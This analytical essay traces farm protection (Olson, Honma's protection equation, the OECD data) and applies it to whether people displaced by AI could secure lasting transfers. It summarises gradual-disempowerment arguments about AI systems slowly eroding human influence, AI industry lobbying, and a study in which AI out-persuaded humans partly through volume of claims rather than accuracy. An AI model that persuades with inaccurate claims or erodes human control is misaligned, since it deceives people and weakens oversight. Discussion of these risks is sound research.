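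This account depends very little on the falling number of farmers. Olson would expect a country with good roads to subsidise its farmers even if a third of its people farmed. He also expected the largest subsidies in rich countries with little good land, because they import food and can therefore support farmers through tariffs, whose cost is less conspicuous than that of payments from the treasury.

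Distance also helps explain why farmers turned to government. Strikers can picket a factory gate, but nobody can picket the whole countryside to stop farmers from selling. Between 1929 and 1932, American industry cut its output by nearly half, and the prices farmers paid fell only about a fifth. Farm output fell about 3 percent, and the prices farmers received fell by more than half.

Olson knew of no study that measured the worldwide pattern. Acemoglu and Robinson mention a case that Olson's theory does not easily explain. Colombia's coffee growers were mostly smallholders in a poor country, yet they got a strong national association in the 1920s, when political entrepreneurs found it worthwhile to organise them.

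They also suggest that undemocratic countries tax farmers for a simpler reason: the largest group is the largest source of revenue. If farmers earn 60 percent of national income and the government needs 15 percent of national income in revenue, exempting farmers means taking 37.5 percent of what everyone else earns.

Korea is also a problem for Olson's theory. Its protection rate rose from −4 percent in 1965 to 117 percent in 1980, under authoritarian governments that controlled the national farm cooperatives. Roads and schools had improved, as the theory requires, but farmers had little independent organisation to lobby through.

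### Honma and Hayami's estimates

The best-known attempt to measure what drives farm protection is *Structure of agricultural protection in industrial countries* (Honma and Hayami, 1986). It estimated protection rates for ten countries from 1955 to 1980 and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, using factors that included farming's competitiveness, its share of the economy and world farm prices.

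Honma (1993), in *Japan's Agricultural Policy and Protection Growth*, extended the work to 14 countries and to 1987. Here are his protection rates for six of them, averaged over twelve commodities.

| Country | 1955 | 1970 | 1980 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | −46% | 29% | 117% | 160% |
| Japan | 18% | 74% | 85% | 151% |
| Switzerland | 60% | 96% | 126% | 218% |
| France | 33% | 47% | 30% | 81% |
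| United Kingdom | 40% | 27% | 35% | 79% |
| United States | −2% | 11% | 0% | 23% |

The rates are slightly too low, especially for exporters, because Honma compared prices at the farm with prices at the port and did not subtract the cost of transport between them. Much of the jump in 1987 came from a fall in the dollar, which made world prices lower in other currencies.

Honma then estimated how protection varied with three things at once, using 112 observations. His basic equation is

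ln *P* = 10.481 − 0.381 ln *C* + 0.345 ln *S* − 0.117 (ln *S*)² − 0.946 ln *T*

*P* is 100 plus the protection rate. *C* measures how productive farm workers are compared with workers in the whole economy, on a scale where the United States in 1975 is 100. *S* is the percentage of male workers who farm, and *T* is the price of farm exports relative to manufactured exports on the world market, set to 100 in 1975.

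The two terms in *S* make protection rise and then fall as farmers become fewer. The next table varies only the share of men who farm, for a country whose rate would be 80 percent at the peak.

| Share of male workers in farming | Protection rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 4.4% | 80% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 40% |

Most of the increase comes as farmers fall from 40 percent of male workers to 10 percent, and the rate barely changes between 10 percent and 2 percent. The last row is a guess, since no country in the sample was near 1 percent. Honma's four versions of the equation put the peak where farming makes up 4 to 5 percent of the male labour force or 3 to 4 percent of GDP. Japan was close to that peak in 1987, with 5.7 percent of its male workers in farming. Honma thought its farm lobby was at the height of its power and might slowly weaken.

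Halving farm workers' relative productivity raises *P* by about 30 percent, which would take a country from no protection to a rate of 30 percent. The estimate for *T* is close to −1, so governments were largely holding farm prices steady at home. When world farm prices fell 10 percent relative to the prices of manufactured goods, the gap between domestic and world farm prices widened by nearly enough to cancel the fall.

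Honma used the equation to break down the growth of Japanese protection. Between 1955 and 1975, the shrinking share of farming accounted for 59 to 67 percent of the growth, and lost competitiveness for about another fifth. Between 1975 and 1987, falling world prices accounted for more than nine tenths of it, and the shrinking farm share for at most a tenth. Japan's protection rate doubled in those years, from 76 to 151 percent, but its farmers had mostly kept what they already had. Keeping it still took political strength, since consumers could have asked for the cheaper food.

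### Problems with the estimates

Honma warned that protection also affects the variables he used to explain it. High prices keep people in farming, so heavily protected countries have more farmers than they otherwise would. His estimates may therefore understate how much a shrinking farm share raises protection. High prices also let inefficient farms survive, so the estimates may exaggerate the effect of low productivity.

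Another weakness is that a country's protection this year depends heavily on its protection five years ago, so eight observations of Switzerland provide much less evidence than observations of eight separate countries. In *The Rise of the Agricultural Welfare State* (2000), the political scientist Adam Sheingate raised this point about Honma and Hayami's work. He noted that they had not reported the standard tests for the problem, so weak relationships could look statistically significant.

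Sheingate also cited the economic historian Peter Lindert, who used much of the same data and explained only 29 to 48 percent of the variation. Lindert concluded that the size of the farm sector alone did not reliably explain why richer countries favour farmers.

Most of the observations with very large farm populations come from Korea and Taiwan, neither of which was a democracy for most of the period. The left-hand side of Honma's curve may therefore reflect how dictators treat farmers at different stages of economic growth, which is a poor guide to what a lobby can win from voters.

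The World Bank now has a much larger set of estimates, covering 82 countries and 75 farm products, with an average of 45 years per country between 1955 and 2010. In *Political Economy of Public Policies*, Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013) used these estimates to review economists' explanations for farm policy. They report that the distortions caused by agricultural policy rose from the 1950s to the early 1980s.

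Comparisons of farm protection alone leave out what farmers lose when governments protect other industries. Their review corrects for this with a relative rate of assistance. If policy raises farm prices by 10 percent and the prices of other traded goods by 40 percent, the relative rate is 110/140 − 1, or about −21 percent, so the country favours industry although it protects farmers. If it then cuts industrial protection to 10 percent, the relative rate rises to zero without farmers winning any new protection. Some of the improvement in farmers' position in industrialising countries could have happened this way.

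### Evidence that numbers help

Acemoglu and Robinson read the research as mostly favouring larger groups. One study they cite, *Pressure Groups and Redistribution* (Kristov, Lindert and McClelland, 1992), covers 13 OECD countries from 1960 to 1981. It is weak evidence about farm lobbies because it concerns transfers to poorer people, not farm support. In its model, people choose which group to back and how much effort to make, and they may help a group they feel close to even if they don't belong to it. Kristov, Lindert and McClelland tested the model's implications for economic growth and the distribution of income, and found substantial effects on transfers.

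The idea of sympathy applies to farmers because, when people have only recently left the land, many city voters have parents or brothers who still farm, but a generation or two later few do. Sympathy would therefore make support peak some time after the exodus from farming and then fade, much as it does in Honma's estimates, even if the lobby's strength never changed. Neither study tested this explanation.

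In the 1880s, when cheap grain from overseas pushed down prices, France and Germany protected their farmers with tariffs and Britain did not. More than two fifths of French and German workers were in agriculture, against about one in eight in Britain. The economic historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite attribute the difference to the number of farm voters. Germany also fits Olson's observation that a small group of large landowners could organise even before a country industrialised, for which he gave Prussia as an example. French tariffs are harder to explain this way, because so many French farms were small.

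The best evidence within one country that the number of farmers matters comes from Hansen's study of Congress. He argued that the American farm lobby suffered a marked setback from the 1960s to the 1980s. As people left the land, farm organisations represented fewer constituents, and Congress became less responsive to them. Protection fell from 11 percent in 1970 to zero in 1980, as he would expect. But after crop prices collapsed, protection was 23 percent in 1987 and federal payments were at a record, even though the lobby had lost much of its access.

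### Five changes that came together

As countries grow richer, farmers become a smaller share of workers and easier to organise. Food takes less of the average household's budget, farm incomes fall behind those in the cities, and more people share the cost of helping each farmer. Honma's equation can separate the effects of farming's lost competitiveness and world prices from those of these other changes. It can't show whether a smaller farm share matters because farmers organise better, because food is cheaper relative to wages, or because the cost is spread more widely.

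Britain around 1900 helps separate the effects of some of the five changes. Only about one worker in ten farmed, so the cost of subsidizing each farmer could be spread over many people. Britain also had railways, a literate population and stable politics, as Olson's theory requires, and its farmers had trouble competing with imports. Yet it had almost no farm protection until the 1930s. Food took more than half of a typical working-class family's spending, so a 20 percent increase in food prices would have cost such a family over 10 percent of its budget, compared with 2 percent for a family that spends a tenth of its budget on food. Of the five changes, Britain most clearly lacked cheaper food relative to income.

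The share of household budgets spent on food should matter less where taxpayers fund farm support. *The Growth of Agricultural Protection* (Zietz and Valdés 1993) reports that most American support came from the government budget, while consumers paid for most of it in the European Community and East Asia. Rising incomes may therefore be a better explanation for Europeans' tolerance of high food prices than for American farm payments.

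The United States after 1945 is the opposite case. By 1970 farming's share of workers had fallen from 16 percent to 4, organising had become cheaper, and Americans were spending a smaller part of their income on food. Protection, at 11 percent in 1970, was still far below European levels. What the United States lacked was a farm sector that couldn't compete. Zietz and Valdés calculated that it had 794 hectares of cropland per thousand people, against 39 in Japan. (Honma's rates don't fully capture American programmes that paid farmers to leave land idle, but including them would not close a gap of this size.)

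Differences between products within a country also suggest that lost competitiveness matters. Korea and Taiwan supported pork much less than many other farm products. Zietz and Valdés thought this might be because raising pigs doesn't require grazing land, which both countries lacked. The same farm population thus got less help with a product it could produce cheaply.

Farmers also had ways to adjust without help. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, cereals' share of farm output fell by a third or more in Japan, Korea and Taiwan, while the share of livestock, fruit and vegetables doubled or tripled. As people get richer, they buy more of these foods but hardly any more rice. Farmers who switched still faced rising wages and land prices, and many of them got protection anyway.

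Falling farm incomes could raise government support for farmers even if they never organised. The conference paper *Institutional Determinants of Public Policy* contrasts the models of Olson and Becker with one in which politicians compete for voters on their own initiative. If voters care more about falling behind than about small costs, a politician can gain more political support from farmers whose incomes are lagging than he loses among people who pay a little more for bread. This would fit Korea, where farmers were protected before they had much independent organisation. Lindert, however, doubted that the relative poverty of farmers explained why richer countries favoured them more.

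The weakest evidence is for the claim that smaller farm groups organise better. Sheingate quotes a review by Tolley and others that called it "unclear" how important free riding and organising costs are in explaining differences in policy. Honma's equation includes no measure of organisation, such as the share of farmers who pay dues.

### Institutions in the United States, France and Japan

Countries with similar numbers of farmers may also treat them differently because of how they make decisions. Sheingate compared farm policy in the United States, France and Japan, and argued that the openness of Congress let in consumer groups, environmentalists and people who wanted to cut the budget. Many political scientists had thought that its specialised committees and many points of access made it easy for farm groups to capture policy. Each redrawing of House districts also moved seats from the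 countryside to the suburbs, and after 1974 new budget rules held the agriculture committees to spending limits.

His main example was the 1996 switch to fixed payments, which he considered a successful cut to a welfare programme, but Congress brought back price-linked payments within six years. His more modest claim, that American institutions gave farm groups no particular advantage, has held up better. It is consistent with low American protection rates, although the country's abundance of land could also explain them.

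In France and Japan the government dealt with farmers more exclusively. French ministers gave two allied unions a role in running policy, and some scholars expected groups in that position to defend their programmes better than competing lobbies could. Each year the Japanese government set the price at which it bought rice, taking into account production costs and wages outside farming. Rising city wages therefore tended to push up the price of rice without farmers having to persuade the government again. The price was so high that growers produced far more rice than people ate, and from 1969 the government limited planting. By the early 1990s, it was keeping almost a third of paddy fields out of rice.

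Japanese farm votes also carried extra weight, because rural districts had more seats per voter than cities. Honma wrote that in the general elections around 1990 no party dared to speak up for freer farm trade. But his estimates suggest that Japan's political institutions added little to its farm protection. When he added a separate term for Japan to his equation, it made no significant difference, so Japanese protection was about what he would expect of any country with the same farm share, productivity and world prices.

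Membership of the European Community raised producer prices relative to world prices by about 10 percent. Neutrality raised them by about 17 percent in Sweden and Switzerland. Honma thought these two countries were willing to pay more to avoid depending on imported food in a war.

### Support since the 1980s

Farm support in OECD countries has fallen since the late 1980s, whereas it should have kept rising if farm lobbies kept growing stronger as the number of farmers fell. The OECD estimates that support averaged about 37 percent of gross farm receipts in its member countries in 1986–88, equivalent to a protection rate of about 59 percent. In recent years the average has been below 20 percent of receipts, or a protection rate under 25 percent. The European figure fell from close to 40 percent of receipts in the late 1980s to 17.4 percent in 2023–25.

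Honma's curve predicts some decline, since farming's share of workers in most of these countries is now below the level at which the curve peaks. But part of the fall comes from the starting date, because world prices were unusually low in the mid-1980s. With domestic prices unchanged, a 20 percent rise in world farm prices would cut a protection rate of 59 percent to about 32 percent.

Foreign governments, which don't answer to the farmers affected, also pushed rates down. Japan ended import quotas on ten farm products after an international trade panel declared them illegal in 1988. It dropped its quotas on beef and oranges in 1991, after negotiations with the United States, a major market for Japanese manufactures. The 1994 world trade agreement then limited the more distorting kinds of farm support in all member countries. Neither Olson's theory nor Honma's equation includes this kind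 of pressure.

Other measures of power show mixed results. Organisation has weakened in some places, as when France's largest farm alliance lost its majority in the 2025 chamber elections. Total transfers vary by year. USDA recorded $16.7 billion in direct payments in 1987, or $40 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on the price index. The forecast for 2026 was $43.6 billion. In years of bad prices or emergencies, American farmers therefore get about as much after inflation as they did forty years ago, but in good years such as 2024 they get far less.

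Transfers per farmer have held up best, because the remaining farms produce more. If a European farm now sells three times as much as it did in 1987, valued at world prices, a 21 percent protection rate gives the farm about as much money as a 64 percent rate did then.

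## Whether people displaced by AI could obtain lasting transfers

Few farm families live on public transfers alone. The direct payments USDA forecast for 2026 equal about 30 percent of net farm income, and most American farm households also earn money off the farm. If AI systems did most work, many people would have little income besides transfers.

Writers on whether people displaced by AI could obtain lasting transfers mostly compare them with groups other than farmers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) compare them with the citizens of oil states. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of that paper, added the English aristocracy in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Farmers are a different kind of comparison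 because they won most of their transfers from elected governments.

### The argument that states look after people they need

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that could happen without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil revenue needs its people less, and can stay in power by paying the army and the elite. If AI companies paid most taxes and AI systems staffed the army and the police, any government could be in that position. Other writers call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that often leaves ordinary people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals.

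Oil states differ, though. Norway invests its oil income for the whole population, while in Equatorial Guinea a small circle around the president has kept most of it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it is more relevant to the rich countries that support their farmers today.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people without wages might live on capital income or on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. But they worry that a basic income would weaken its recipients, because the government would no longer depend on taxing their wages, while they would depend on it for a share of AI profits.

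Duvenaud told Wiblin that people with no work to offer could get more only by campaigning for it. If the money for basic income were fixed, a larger cheque for one group would mean a smaller one for another, and each group would have reason to argue that the others deserved less. He also expected governments to restrict protest, since no state could cope if 30 or 40 percent of its people had the time to block roads every day. He conceded that people might persuade the government to increase the total, and might keep a small share of the economy's income for ever.

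Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, similarly argues that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Owners of robots would have less to fear from strikes. Governments could also use AI to suppress protest. Carvalho cites research that found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, which reduced further unrest. He therefore sees no reason for elites to pay for a basic income. He describes this as a worst case, and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

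### The argument that people would keep an income

Wiblin suggested that people could lose most of their share of the economy and still become richer. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century. If the economy grew a hundredfold and ordinary people's share fell to 2 percent, they would have more than three times as much as before. At the growth rates of 20 to 30 percent a year that some forecasters expect from AI, a hundredfold increase would take 18 to 25 years.

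Duvenaud agreed that this period might be pleasant for most people. He expected trouble later, when a growing machine economy started to compete with people for land or energy. If ordinary people's incomes tripled but land prices rose tenfold, they could afford more of almost everything except housing.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, argues that humans would keep an income through ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50 percent. But the reply's author expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital, so ownership would protect some humans but not most. About two fifths of American households own no shares, even through a pension plan.

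Most displaced people would therefore depend on the government or on the generosity of owners, unless owners had their own reasons to pay.

### Owners who want customers

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which the owners of modern technology hold all political power. They have no reason to tax themselves to please voters, but they need customers. AI replaces skilled workers and leaves everyone with the same low income from manual work, so the middle class that used to buy more expensive goods disappears.

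People in the model buy one unit of each good, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Suppose each worker earns $10,000, and each good sells for $1,000 and costs $500 to make. Workers buy the first ten goods, and the company that makes the twelfth sells nothing.

A one-third tax on profits would pay for a basic income of $2,000. Each worker could then buy twelve goods, and the maker of the twelfth would keep $333 from each sale. The makers of the first ten goods would rather have no tax, because everyone buys from them anyway. If a single owner set policy, the basic income would depend on which good that owner made.

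The answer also depends on how much tax the state can collect. If the maximum rate were 20 percent, workers could not afford the twelfth good. Its maker might then prefer to block AI so that skilled workers could still buy it.

Saint-Paul then let the owners compete by offering money to politicians, and the tax fell to zero. In the example, the owners pay $2,000 per worker in tax. The workers spend it on two more goods, which together cost $1,000 to make, so the owners get back only half of what they paid. The owners' combined profit falls from $5,000 per worker to $4,000, so the makers of necessities can outbid the companies that want the tax. If they expected AI to bring high taxes anyway, they would pay to block AI instead.

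Farm policy has produced a similar alliance with a different result. In 1985 grain merchants gained from payments that kept farmers planting, and taxpayers covered the cost, whereas the owners in Saint-Paul's model must pay themselves. Businesses would find a basic income more attractive if someone else paid for it, so funding it with a tax on AI companies might make it more appealing to supermarkets and landlords.

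The model gives voters no power, so it can't show what they would do. Saint-Paul notes that a worker who could set the tax would choose a positive one.

### Whether governments needed farmers

Farmers are a partial counterexample to the claim that governments look after only the people they need. Their support lasted for decades, even though rich countries could have imported more of their food, as Britain did around 1900. American farmers paid little tax while they collected large subsidies, and they had little power to withhold food, as the failed strikes of the 1960s showed.

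Being needed helped farmers win support, as in Britain under rationing and in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. But British farm support has continued for more than seventy years since rationing ended.

This counterexample is limited because these governments still needed everyone else. Farmers lobbied politicians who had to win elections, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that democracy owes much to the state's dependence on its people. Farm support shows that a democracy may keep paying a small group it could do without, but it doesn't show whether a country that needed hardly anyone would remain a democracy.

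Pensioners resemble displaced people more closely in some ways, since there are many of them and they have no work to withhold. Carvalho thinks rich countries can't afford their welfare states in the long run but can't dismantle them either, and gives American Social Security as an example. But most workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and pensioners can say they paid for theirs. A bookkeeper who lost her job to AI at 50 could make the same claim, but a 20-year-old who never found a first job could not.

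### What farmers had besides votes

Farm support also raised the price of land, so farmers who had bought at the higher price had a reason to defend the support. People cannot sell a basic income as farmers can sell land, but they would take out mortgages and sign leases that they could afford only with that income. Banks and landlords would then have a reason to oppose cuts.

Alaska offers some evidence on how well a cash payment to nearly everyone lasts. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Most of the state's voters receive it, and they don't have to do anything in return. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state still pays the dividend, but usually at less than the formula amount. Support from a majority of voters was enough to keep the payment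 but not to protect its size, partly because the dividend competes for money with schools and other services that the same voters want.

Governments could support the price of what farmers produced without paying farmers directly. The nearest equivalent for other workers is a rule that protects their jobs. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment after a strike. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months. Unlike most farmers, both groups could stop production by refusing to work.

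Protecting jobs can waste as much as supporting crops. If an AI system can do a $50,000 job for $5,000, the employer could pay the worker $45,000 a year to stay at home and be no worse off. The worker may still prefer the job because it is more secure. A later government could cancel the payments, while a company would find it hard to operate without the people it has to employ. Saint-Paul suggests that a ban on AI could protect workers' income in the same way, since companies might avoid a profit tax but would have to pay skilled workers to produce anything.

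This protection depends on workers organising while employers still need them. Farmers also won their programmes while they were numerous, and kept them as their numbers fell. Over time, displaced people would have more votes but fewer jobs to strike from.

### What a majority of votes is worth

If most people lost their work to AI, transfer recipients would be a majority of voters, whereas farmers are a tiny minority in most rich countries. But large numbers and need have not always protected recipients from cuts. The 2025 law that raised American farm spending also cut food aid, which went to about 40 million people, more than twenty for every farm in the country. Many food aid recipients don't vote, and they have no organisation like the Farm Bureau.

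Displaced people might stay as unorganised as Olson found the unemployed to be. But they would include many accountants, programmers and managers, who are more likely to vote than the poor and have more experience running organisations. They would also have plenty of time to contribute, which favours large groups in Esteban and Ray's model.

If a tax on the owners of AI companies funded the transfers, the owners would resemble the largest sugar growers more than the consumers who ignore the sugar programme, because they would have millions or billions at stake. Each displaced person would have perhaps $20,000 a year at stake, which is far harder to ignore than the price of sugar.

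### Counting voters and counting economic agents

Whether displaced people would resemble farmers depends on political and legal institutions. Suppose that AI systems can't vote or own property, that elections decide taxes, and that the government can collect those taxes from the systems' owners. Displaced people would then be a large majority living on payments from a few owners, whereas farm support is paid by the majority to a small group.

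If AI systems earned wages, owned property, paid tax and influenced the government, people would be a small minority of economic agents, even if they were still the only voters. A basic income would then spread its cost over many payers, as farm support does. The reply to Kulveit and colleagues argues that competition probably wouldn't lead to this arrangement, because people can have AI systems make money for them without giving the systems any.

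The next table applies Becker's cost-spreading argument to a country of one million people that pays a basic income of $20,000. In the first case, 100,000 owners support the other 900,000 people. In the second, 49 million AI systems support all one million people, so humans are 2 percent of the economic agents. Suppose a tax of 1 percent of income wastes 1 cent on the last dollar raised, a tax of 10 percent wastes 10 cents, and so on.

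| | 100,000 human owners pay | 49 million AI systems pay |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $18 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost for each payer | $180,000 | $408 |
| Waste on the last dollar if payers earn $50 billion | 36 cents | 40 cents |
| Waste on the last dollar if payers earn $500 billion | 3.6 cents | 4 cents |

The waste from funding a transfer depends on the payers' total income and hardly at all on their number. When farmers left the land, they took other jobs and brought new income into the tax base, so the number of taxpayers and their total income grew together. Copying an AI system a million times would reduce the waste from transfers to humans only if the copies produced more.

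The number of payers would still affect how hard they fought. An owner who pays $180,000 has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. A human taxpayer might ignore a bill of $408, but AI systems might not ignore it if they could organise more easily than people.

The table also shows how much larger a basic income would be than farm support. In the first case, at the lower income, it would take 36 percent of the country's income. Governments spent an average of 0.4 percent of GDP on farm support from their budgets in 2024, about a ninetieth of that share. The economy would have to grow ninetyfold before a $20,000 payment fell to the same share, which would take 17 to 25 years at growth of 20 to 30 percent a year and more than two centuries at 2 percent.

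Even this assumes that people would be content with $20,000 while the owners' incomes rose ninetyfold. If people wanted payments that kept pace with those incomes, the tax would stay at 36 percent. Japan's rice farmers got something similar, because the price of their crop reflected city wages.

### How much a tax on AI would waste

The waste would also depend on what the government taxed. Suppose investors will build a $100 million data centre only if they expect to earn at least $10 million a year. If it earns $50 million, the government can take half of the extra $40 million and they will still build it. A tax on this extra profit wastes very little. In Saint-Paul's model, companies never produce less when the tax rises, and a higher tax even increases total sales.

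A general tax on capital income also falls on ordinary investments. If a new data centre would earn $11 million a year, a 15 percent tax would leave $9.35 million. If that is too little for investors to build it, the government collects nothing from it. Dorrell cites a study by International Monetary Fund researchers that modelled how a 15 percent tax on capital income would affect British households. Many households ended up with higher incomes, but the total income lost was more than twice the revenue raised. In Becker's model, taxpayers facing such losses would fight the tax hard.

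The two results are compatible if large AI companies earn far more than investors require. Carvalho thinks they might, but notes that cheap models such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek could reduce their market power. If AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, there would be less excess profit to tax. Some of the gain would instead reach people as lower prices, which help only those with money to spend.

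Governments would also have to replace the taxes that workers now pay. Taxes on employment made up about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain, according to Dorrell. If these taxes fell by half and nothing else changed, American revenue would drop by a third and British revenue by almost a quarter, just as more people needed support.

Countries without large AI companies would have a harder time funding transfers. Carvalho expects these companies to shift profits to tax havens, for example by charging their foreign subsidiaries for the use of patents and software. He also imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family buys and sells less, so the government has fewer transactions to tax. The government could still tax the family's fields, and French farmers already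 help to fund their chambers of agriculture through a land tax.

Carvalho expects governments to make a tax deal with the AI companies, which would give the companies a say in how governments spent the money. Farmers never depended on so few payers. If ten companies each paid a tenth of the $18 billion in the example and one moved abroad, each person's basic income would fall by $2,000 a year.

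## The cost of organising for people, AI firms and AI systems

If ten companies paid for everyone's basic income, any one of them could profitably lobby against it alone, and they would do the same over much smaller threats. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A law that cut that value by 0.01% would cost its owners $140 million, more than the AI industry's largest campaign fund raised in its first months. In Olson's terms, the AI companies are a privileged group and displaced people would be a latent one, but copies of an AI system might fit neither type.

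### What AI companies spend on politics

The table compares recent federal lobbying by three AI companies with that of two membership organisations. AARP is the main American association for people over 50.

| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
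| AARP | July–September 2023 | $3.9 million |
| American Farm Bureau Federation | Average quarter of 2022 | $0.53 million |

Each company's figure was its highest on record. The figures are not exactly comparable, because Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two report under the lobbying law. The AARP figure comes from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

The bigger technology companies spend more. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

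Campaign money comes from very few people. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It favours a single national approach to AI regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) names OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife and the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as the network's biggest donors.

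AI firms do not all want the same policies, though. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of Public First's $80 million to Anthropic, but a source told Axios in June that the company had given nothing after the first $20 million.

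### A vote lost 99 to 1

In 2025, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans put the ban in the same tax and spending bill that raised reference prices for crops, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

The companies lost to organised opponents. These included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Governors and attorneys general are few, already have national associations and would have lost powers of their own. The crop associations' request for federal money did not threaten anyone as directly.

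A second attempt, in the 2026 defence policy law, also failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). By late November 2026 the administration had tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but Congress had not passed a statute overriding them. Companies had more success in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law, and the state replaced it in May, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

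The 2026 elections also show the limits of campaign money. In a New York congressional primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, while groups on the other side spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner pledged to pursue the same AI agenda (Fortune, 2026). In November, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that two committees in or close to the Leading the Future network had put $4.8 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, but their candidate lost.

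These defeats are weak evidence that the money achieved nothing. The president's party usually loses midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Many safer candidates backed by the network won. But voters had noticed the AI industry, a problem sugar growers don't have. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision.

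Leading the Future copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose committee did well in 2024. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so few people cared what Congress did about it. The network seems to have recognised that voters might care more about AI. It planned to advertise on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if the advertisements never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

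### Whether cheaper tools help large groups more

AI tools could draft letters, find people with the same complaint and read every amendment to a bill. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could make it practical for large numbers of people to bargain over harms they now leave to governments.

Companies would have the same tools, but equal access can still favour the larger group because it has more members to involve. In the earlier example from Levine and Modica's model, involving each member cost $200, and a group of 1,000 could take $9.8 million before a group of 49,000 had a reason to fight. If AI cuts the cost to $20 for both groups, the small group can still outbid the large one, but the amount it can safely take falls to $980,000, which reduces each member's share from $9,800 to $980.

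This only works if the tools bring the cost of taking part below what a member gains from it. In the earlier contest between groups of the same two sizes, taking part was worth about half a cent to a member of the large group. Suppose an AI tool cuts the time needed to take part from ten minutes to ten seconds. For someone who values an hour at $20, ten seconds is still worth more than five cents. Better information doesn't always help either. A shopper whose AI assistant explains the sugar programme will learn that it costs her $3 to $10 a year, which is so little that she has good reason to keep ignoring it.

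Displaced people would have thousands of dollars at stake, so ignorance would be a smaller problem for them than for sugar buyers. Free riding would remain a problem, and a personal AI agent that faithfully pursued its owner's financial interest would advise the owner to let others pay the dues.

### Evidence on AI persuasion

Few people join a campaign before hearing from it, and AI can now hold these conversations better than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

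AI moved opinions further than all four groups of human persuaders. Its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary participants, 5.6 over the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 over elite debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

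The AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

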